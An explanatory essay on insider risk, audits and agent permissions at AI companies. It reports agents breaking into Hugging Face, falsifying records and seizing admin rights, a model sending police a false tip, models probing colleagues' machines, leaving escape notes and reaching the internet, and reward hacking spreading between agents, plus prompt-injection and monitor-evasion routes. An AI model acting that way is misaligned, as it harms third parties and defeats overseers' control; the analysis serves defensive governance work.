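Each fingerprint depends on its own entry and every earlier one, so if Ben alters entry 40 of 100, every fingerprint from h₄₀ onwards changes. He can recalculate them all, but if someone outside his control already has a copy of the original h₁₀₀, the new one will not match it. The method detects changes made after the copy leaves the company. It cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, or an event that happened while the log was off.

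### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unusual attempt by outsiders to reconstruct the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel the agents had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

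| What an investigator needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Complete records | A bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel |
| Reliable records | Small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts |
| Matching clocks | Approximate start and end times; METR estimated the rest and checked its method against 20 exact times |
| Matching identities | Most messages traced to an agent, judging by a random sample of 100 |
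| Access to people and systems | Long conversations with nine researchers; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Freedom to choose the questions | Seven agreed questions, and dates that OpenAI set |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the outline of the terms |

The investigators could see more with each visit. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for any contact with the main channel. On the third visit, they learned that they had misread part of an agent's name as the name of a project phase. They would have missed this mistake if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

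The dates in scope ended on July 13, but OpenAI copied the messages on July 20. According to OpenAI, agents had by then gained administrator permissions on a system that ran the channel. The agents could have altered messages in the days before the copy, and METR had no transcripts from those days to check. METR thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out.

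To contain the danger, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR could not question it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Putting containment before the inquiry was probably right, but a company could plan for this by keeping a supervised copy for investigators.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced judgement calls in the editing. It also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions except what the report pointed out. These disclosures help readers weigh the findings, which are good evidence of what the agents did.

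They reveal much less about who at OpenAI should answer for it. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, and how well OpenAI investigated and planned its repairs. A board would need to know all three to decide whether an employee or an executive was at fault. METR has separately called for independent investigations of root causes, which would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

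A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for the terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates American air crashes and can subpoena evidence. By law, its accident reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist its conclusions. It too depends partly on the organisations it investigates, because manufacturers and airlines give it technical help, but they cannot choose its questions or edit its findings.

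### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

On July 18, 2026, a model performing example tasks for Anthropic on randomly selected web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered this on September 28, told the police on October 7 and made the incident public two days later.

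| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew that a model had sent the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip | Nobody |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in a review of its records | Anthropic |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | Anthropic and the police |
| October 9 | Anthropic contacts a federal AI unit and publishes a report | The public |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident and another nine to tell the police, so faster reporting would have shortened the delay only a little.

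The police had the model's false tip all along but had no reason to examine it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had a transcript of what the model did, but nobody there had read it. Only Anthropic could have connected the tip to the test, because the message was anonymous and the police did not know about the test.

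Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Different people may have written the instructions, chosen the pages and allowed access to the live internet, and each choice might look reasonable alone. But a model that performs tasks on random pages will sooner or later find a form whose submissions real people read. Somebody responsible for the whole test could have foreseen that, so the argument from many hands is a poor excuse for Anthropic here.

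Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic had begun reviewing its test transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The review had already uncovered more serious incidents, in which models reached outside companies' systems. Anthropic dated the earliest of these to April. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents arose in tests built by the same outside partner. Each organisation ran part of the arrangement, and the false assumption about internet access went uncorrected for months.

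Occasional spot checks would have been almost useless for finding a rare incident. If an incident appears in only one of 481 million transcripts, a random sample of a million has about a 0.2% chance of including it. An auditor needs software that searches for suspicious actions, and someone has to decide what counts as suspicious before the search begins.

Other published delays are shorter. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, an article in Romanian about six reports that OpenAI published in September, gives delays of 22 and ten days between occurrence and discovery in two cases. These figures do not establish that OpenAI finds problems faster, because companies can publish delays only for incidents they have found, and incidents nobody has noticed yet may have the longest delays.

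Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such behaviour, and has moved some tests offline or stopped running them. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company requires hacking tests to run without internet access by default, including those that partners run on their own equipment. This deals with the gap between the two organisations better than a clearer contract would, because a partner's mistaken belief does less damage if there is no internet connection. On the day Anthropic published its report, the US government said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

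### Reading everything safely

An auditor who could search all of a company's transcripts, code and access records would be the most valuable person to bribe or hack. The few researchers who can see across compartments pose the same risk, but an auditor may also need to read the security team's files. Companies can reduce this risk in several ways.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What remains |
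|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The auditor altering the model or the evidence | Copying and remembering secrets |
| Split audit teams | One auditor giving away everything | Faults that span several teams' areas |
| Supervised rooms | Copying files | Remembered secrets, and slower work |
| Outside evaluators | Pressure from the company's own managers | The company's control over what they see, and another organisation to attack |

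Read-only access has few drawbacks and should be the rule for every auditor. It also makes auditors' findings more credible, since nobody can accuse them of planting evidence. But anything an auditor's account can read can still leak through it.

Splitting the work need not leave so many gaps if the auditors' areas overlap. Suppose a system has seven parts, A to G, and seven auditors who each read three:

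| Auditor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | A, B, C | A, D, E | A, F, G | B, D, F | B, E, G | C, D, G | C, E, F |

Every pair of parts has an auditor who reads both, yet nobody reads more than 43% of the system. Two corrupt auditors could leak at most five of the seven parts, so leaking everything would take at least three. The drawbacks are that each part has three readers instead of one, and that only seven of the 35 possible groups of three parts have an auditor who reads all three. The arrangement would suit a company that worries mostly about conflicts between two teams' work. It would be worse at catching a fault like the three-step prompt change, unless the auditors could compare notes.

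Outside evaluators need different amounts of access for different jobs. With "black-box" access they can only question a model and read its answers, while "white-box" access extends to the weights, training data and documents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares six types of access with seven kinds of security risk, including stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after the evaluation ends. It recommends least privilege and temporary access for evaluators, as for a company's own staff.

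Their framework draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It covers independent researchers and evaluation companies but not government regulators, and its severity ratings are indicative judgements. It is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how often evaluators leak secrets. They also recognise that companies that restrict access for security may leave evaluators without the information they need.

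These methods work best together. An internal auditor could search everything through a read-only system that logs each search, and a second person could monitor those logs. An outside evaluator could then ask to see particular records in a supervised room. Neither would keep a permanent copy of everything, and the evaluator could notice if the auditor's search had left something out.

### What the laws require

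California, New York and the European Union all ask developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage such risks. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice binds the companies that sign it, while others must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

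| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | No named officer required in the published framework | The same | Must assign responsibility for serious risks throughout the company |
| Internal governance | Must describe how it ensures that the company follows its framework | The same | Must give those responsible suitable resources |
| Insider risk | Must describe how it secures unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use | The same | Must protect against insider threats, including from models |
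| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

New York nearly went further in requiring companies to name who is responsible. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law required companies to designate senior compliance personnel in a safety protocol, which lawmakers later replaced with a published framework like California's. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the framework must cover internal governance and the protection of unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", but it does not have to name an officer. The company is accountable to the state but can decide who is responsible internally.

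The EU Code is more specific. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, monitoring them, and checking that the management works. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. This separates duties at the top of the company, where separation is most likely to matter if a senior manager is the problem.

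Published documents often leave out who is responsible for what. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a typical AI company using laws and companies' frameworks and reports. They found no named person or body for four tasks: setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting an AI model, and reporting incidents. Someone had authority to expand an AI model's use before an audit, but they found no one with authority to reduce it. They note that companies may have such people without disclosing them. Even so, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has these responsibilities until something goes wrong.

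In New York, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and California's law has the same condition. This leaves out a central danger of divided access, because an insider could copy the weights and the company would not have to report it under that heading if nobody was hurt. A commentator quoted by Transformer thought that the Hugging Face attack would not have qualified either. METR's later findings make this less certain, because New York's definition includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring. But the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

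SB 53 gives some employees a way to report dangers without going through their managers. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), companies may not punish covered employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who happens to find a fault where two teams' work meets may not be covered.

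Neither California nor Illinois sets a minimum standard for the safety practices that companies describe. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found SB 53 only partly or vaguely aligned with ten principles that include accountability and governance. In California, the largest developers send the state confidential summaries of their internal risks every three months or on another agreed schedule, and Transformer reports that a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only that a company follows its own safety plan and will not assess the plan's quality.

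### Auditors inside the company

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that companies should set one up without waiting for the law to require it. He recommends an arrangement common in large companies, in which the teams that do the work manage its risks, and a separate risk group advises and monitors them. Internal auditors then check both and report to the board of directors instead of senior management. The auditors could find controls that are documented but not used, correct an overly optimistic account given to the board, and receive reports from worried staff.

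The American telecoms company WorldCom is a good example of what internal auditors can do and what can stop them. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team discovered that the company had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. WorldCom's outside auditors had missed the fraud. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but her team carried on, partly at night, and traced the entries through the accounting system. Cooper then reported the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee.

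The team succeeded because it could read the original entries and reach the board. But Cooper normally reported to Sullivan on many matters, and a less determined auditor might have agreed to wait. One famous success is weak evidence of how often internal auditors fail, since the public rarely hears about the frauds they miss. Vaughan's findings about NASA's safety units are a reason to let the board, not the chief executive, set an AI auditor's budget and decide whether to dismiss them. An AI auditor would also need enough technical skill to question a training run, which ordinary financial auditors lack.

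Delaney and colleagues propose that companies also write a risk report whenever they begin to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover means, motive and opportunity for both rogue models and disloyal staff. For staff, this includes how much more harm they could do with the internal model than with a public one, how the company vets them, and how many people have each level of access. Companies would send the section on insiders to regulators confidentially, because it could help an attacker.

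A standard format would let a regulator compare companies and spot unanswered questions more easily. But the company would be describing itself, and few people would read the confidential section. Anthropic has tried to widen that group. In a report under its current safety policy, it said it had given the unredacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to technical employees more broadly, and would give it to some outside reviewers. It asks all the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Employees can compare the text with what they know of the company's practice, though they may hesitate to criticise their employer.

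Internal auditors could check the numbers before a company sends such a report. They should count people by effective access. In the five-administrator example, this would add Eli to a list that names only Ana.

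## When AI agents search and administer the system

A list of who has effective access is incomplete if it leaves out AI agents. Many employees of AI companies now work through them. By OpenAI's own count, 98% of its employees used its Codex agents in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). An agent that can gather scattered information is as useful to a thief as to an engineer looking for a fault. Agents also hold permissions, so a company has to decide whose permissions they use and whether one agent may approve another's work.

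### Scattered information becomes easy to find

A company can protect information without meaning to, by spreading it over more files than anyone has time to read. Suppose all staff can open 100,000 documents, and each document takes three minutes to read. Reading them all would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. An AI agent might search them in an afternoon, with no change to anyone's permissions. Documents may also be harmless separately but revealing together. For example, a room booking, a flight and a message about lunch might show which executive is meeting which minister.

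The Reuters report carried by NDTV describes this problem at OpenAI. The shared repository that holds most of the company's code was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack, though OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. That is a good answer to the worry that someone could copy a model, but a weaker one to the worry about search, because an agent may be able to piece together a plan or a technique from files that nobody thought sensitive.

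The engineer charged in October with hiding a recorder at OpenAI may be an example. According to a court filing, the engineer used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times story, identifies the tool as Codex. It adds that prosecutors say the engineer repeatedly asked about meetings with a Saudi ministry and requested related internal context such as Slack messages. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and defence lawyers say the government has produced no evidence of work for Saudi intelligence. If the allegation is true, the tool may have returned only files the engineer was entitled to open.

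Searching this way does leave better evidence, because investigators can see from the logged questions what someone wanted to know, not just that they opened a calendar. A careful insider would ask incriminating questions elsewhere. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors allege that the engineer used a chatbot account belonging to the engineer's wife to research how to build the recorder. But an outside chatbot can't search internal files unless someone first copies them out, and the copying also leaves traces.

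Companies can use the same kind of search to trace leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a tool that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. Security staff give it a news article, and it finds files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access to them. The list does little to narrow the search if hundreds of people could open the file. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

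A company can protect its files by letting an assistant search only what the person asking may open. This doesn't help with files that too many people may open, so the company has to find those and restrict them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI uses its models to search its own systems for weaknesses, including excessive permissions and unintended connections. This amounts to working out people's effective access, which is slow to do by hand in a large company. But the results also show the easiest routes to the weights, so the company has to guard those results closely.

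### Testing an AI reviewer on a bug that people missed

An agent that reads widely can also notice faults that lie between different teams' areas of work. Anthropic tested this on the Claude Code bug that had kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Given all the repositories needed for full context, the company's AI code reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 but not the older Opus 4.6.

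So access to more repositories was not enough without a better model. Anthropic evidently thinks the access mattered too, since it is now giving its reviewer additional repositories. That makes sense, because the bug arose from the interaction of three parts of the system.

However, this was one bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes contained it. A reviewer in daily use has to find the few bad changes among thousands of good ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 changes contain such a bug, and that the reviewer finds 8 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the good changes. Engineers would then get about 208 warnings, only 8 of them real, and might soon stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's account gives no false-alarm rate, so it is stronger evidence that a model can find such a bug than that the reviewer would have prevented this one. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which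 may well find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

The remedy also conflicts with keeping knowledge in compartments. If the three parts had been in separate compartments, a reviewer limited to the author's permissions could not have read all three.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at more than 90%. Neither number measures how well the engineers understand the code, since they might study every line or none.

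In a controlled experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group. That group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when checking someone else's code. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it do the work. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

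Neil Perry and colleagues, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Models are much better now, so the finding about the code is out of date, but the finding about misplaced confidence may still hold.

Neither experiment tested experienced engineers who supervise agents for months on a system they already know. Such engineers probably lose less, at least at first. The danger seems greater for their successors, who may never have written the parts they are responsible for. They can ask an agent to explain any file, but they need to know which file to ask about.

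### Whose permissions an agent uses

A company can let an agent act with the permissions of the person who started it. This is simple, but it gives the agent many permissions its task doesn't need, and the log may record the agent's actions as that person's. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found an expected resource missing and began exploring other machines under its owner's account. It also tried, without a good reason, to reach machines belonging to other employees. Those attempts failed, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity.

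The company can instead give each agent its own account. NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about the security of software accounts, recommends this, along with access that lasts only as long as the task. It also warns against approving an agent only once, because the agent's abilities and connections may change after the review. If a company installs a new model under an old account, the model inherits the account's permissions but may behave quite differently from the one it replaced.

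An agent with its own account can become what the programmer Norm Hardy called a "confused deputy" in 1988. Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write files in a protected directory, which also contained the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. An agent that can read every repository and answers questions from all staff could similarly reveal secrets to people who don't have access to them.

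To prevent this, the software has to check the user's permissions as well as the agent's. If *A* is the set of permissions the agent holds, *U* the set its user holds and *T* the set the task needs, the agent should be able to use only

A ∩ U ∩ T,

the permissions that appear in all three sets. Suppose the five administrators share an agent that can both change the live prompt (P) and approve changes (R). Dev, who holds only P, asks it to fix a sentence. Under this rule the agent can make the edit but not approve it. If the software checked only *A*, Dev could use the agent to approve his own change.

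The rule assumes that the agent is working for its user, which may not be true if it reads text from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. A hidden change to the live prompt requires P, R and the power to alter logs (L). Ben's agent could use his P and L, and Chloe's could use her R. If both agents read the same poisoned document, an outsider might gain all three powers without help from a dishonest employee.

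AI Productivity's *How OpenAI Runs Codex Safely Inside Its Own Engineering Org* reports precautions that OpenAI has described for its own engineers' use of Codex: each task runs in a fresh, isolated environment that cannot reach live systems, and consequential actions such as merging code need approval. These precautions make a poisoned document much less dangerous, provided that a person gives the approval and hasn't simply asked the same agent whether to give it.

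### Who answers for what an agent does

A log entry can show which agent acted, but the company can't discipline the agent, and the agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger who had relied on false information about refunds from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling makes the company liable to its customer but doesn't settle who inside the company should be held responsible.

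Suppose Dev asks an agent to free some disk space and it deletes the audit log. Dev should answer for his instruction if it was careless, or for ignoring any warning on the screen, but he may not have known that the agent could alter logs. Eli gave the agent that permission, so Eli is the better person to ask why a disk-cleanup tool needed it. If the model was already known to delete files it shouldn't, whoever released it for internal use should answer for that decision.

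The company can make these questions easier to answer by recording a named owner for every agent account and disabling the account when the owner leaves. When an agent starts another agent, the new one should carry the name of the person at the start of the chain and have no more permissions than the agent that created it. Otherwise an agent could gain access by creating one with more permissions, much as Eli could by creating an account in another name.

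### Treating agents as insiders

Some security specialists would apply the rules for employees to AI systems. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that the definition works just as well if "person" is replaced with "entity". They would judge an AI system by the same four qualities as a new employee: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They concede that benign intentions are harder to define for an AI.

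The comparison with human insiders is most useful on timing and access. Most known insiders became harmful after joining their organisation, so vetting at the start would not have caught them. They also typically gained more access than their role gave them. A company that tests a model only once, before release, and never reviews its permissions would be exposed to the same two problems. Martin and Mercer also ask whether an outsider is directing the insider, which for an agent would include prompt injection.

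But they acknowledge that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them, so a company could end up copying practices that don't work well even on people. Deterrence is also hard to transfer, since an agent has no career or liberty to lose. Unlike employees, who differ in character, copies of a model all have the same weights, so a company can learn about all of them by testing one. It can also repeat the test thousands of times, which it could never do with a person. But a flaw in one copy will be in all the others too.

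The rules about access and continuous monitoring therefore seem worth adopting for agents. Assessing character is less promising, at least until someone shows that an agent's score predicts how it behaves at work.

### Why two copies should count as one approver

If a reviewer misses a fraction *q* of bad changes, and two reviewers' misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss the same bad change is

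q² + ρq(1 − q).

With *q* = 10%, the benefit of the second reviewer depends almost entirely on the correlation.

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Bad changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

Two copies of one model probably belong near the bottom of this table, since they have the same weights. They won't always agree, because their output is partly random and they may have different instructions. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

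An insider can also exploit the randomness by resubmitting a false request until the AI approver accepts it. Suppose the approver wrongly accepts a certain false request 2% of the time. An insider who can submit it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it through (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). A human colleague would become suspicious long before the fiftieth attempt. The company can limit repeated requests, but an insider with access to the same model could still test versions of the request privately and submit only the one that worked.

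Copies may also cooperate if they can leave messages for one another. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how agents could escape the company's restrictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

A company should therefore count all copies of one model as a single approver, however many accounts they have. It should also count an agent and the person who directs it as one approver, or Dev could write a change and have his own agent approve it. Models from different developers are probably more independent, but the research on shared errors is a reason not to treat them as two unrelated people.

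### How cheating spread among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session as an agent. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Honest agents failed the test or reported it, while cheating agents violated their instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments, including those in the table, used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

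| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, in nearly every case rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row was a copy of the model that did the work, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a copy can be a good checker, at least when a clear rule forbids the fault and the copy can see the evidence. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that copies share every blind spot. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record showed them a method that worked, however it was labelled. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but the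 study did not test this.

The results bear more directly on independence. If two agents each cheat 33% of the time independently, both will cheat about 11% of the time. If the second sees the first one's accepted cheat and then cheats 94% of the time, both will cheat about 31% of the time. These figures are a good reason to stop AI approvers from seeing one another's verdicts before giving their own, although approving a request isn't the same as cheating on a test.

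Corrections worked better when they came early. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated when the record did not say whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the cheat had been accepted. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. If a company approves agents' work automatically and audits it a month later, other agents may therefore copy a fault before the audit.

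Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Starting a new session for each task looks like a simple precaution.

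The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Every task in Vaid's own study was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher had planted the first cheat. A company therefore can't use the study to estimate how often such cheating begins in ordinary work.

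### OpenAI's layered safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assumes that any single safeguard may fail. The company combines sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), monitoring, training for good behaviour, and controls on the surrounding systems. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

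During training, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can connect it to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post. The company then depends more on the model's training and on system controls. Agents also begin to use staff permissions at this stage, so the rules about accounts and approvals matter most here. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

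One layer failed on September 20, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration and got limited access to the internet, according to IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The long halt suggests that the company takes such failures seriously and that its isolation was less reliable than it had believed.

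Monitoring has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. OpenAI found that its long-running model could get past a control by taking steps that each looked acceptable but together produced something nobody would have approved. Narrow permissions make approval easier, but an approver who sees one narrow request at a time can miss such a sequence. OpenAI now uses a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When the company replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

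SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is reassuring about problems that people notice, but it doesn't show how many problems both the employees and the monitor missed.

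OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built that can halt research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system itself goes down, which is a sensible choice after outages like Facebook's. The system gives whoever runs it a lot of power. One person should be enough to stop a model, but exempting a model from the system should need two, because an exemption could remove the safeguard without anyone noticing.

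Layers of security protect a company only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is probably the most demanding test available. But if related models do the work, monitor it and test the monitoring, a flaw they share could weaken all three. An administrator who can change the settings of every layer could also weaken them all. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which would at least preserve evidence that neither an agent nor an administrator could edit.

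### One reader of everything

An AI that could read all of a company's files would help most with dispersed knowledge. On Piper Alpha, it could have connected the two permits for the same pump. It could not recover lost knowledge that nobody had written down, such as the role of the impurity in Fogbank. It could not understand unstudied interactions by reading alone, but it could suggest which ones to test and perhaps run the tests. It could use restricted knowledge only by bypassing the company's deliberate restrictions.

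Such a system would again put full knowledge in one place, which compartments are meant to prevent. It would be safer than a person with the same knowledge in one way, because a company can't make an auditor forget a training recipe, but it can end an AI's session and delete what it read, as long as it hasn't also trained the model on the files or kept a full transcript. It would be more dangerous in other ways, because many people could question it at once, and whoever managed access to it could also use it to read anything. That person would be in a position like Eli's, but would control what people can read instead of what they can do.

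A company could limit the danger by restricting what the AI can send out. For example, an AI that reads the files of 20 teams might be allowed to send only alerts that two named teams should talk to each other. There are 190 possible pairs, so one alert carries at most log₂ 190, or about 7.6 bits. A hundred alerts carry about 760 bits, or about 95 characters of text. An attacker who took control of the AI could use those alerts to leak a password but not thousands of lines of training code, although the timing of the alerts might reveal a little more.

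The two teams would then have to find the problem themselves. They would need permission to discuss it and, like Segrè at Oak Ridge, enough knowledge to recognise it. If both teams had left it to AI agents to understand their work, they might have little to tell each other.
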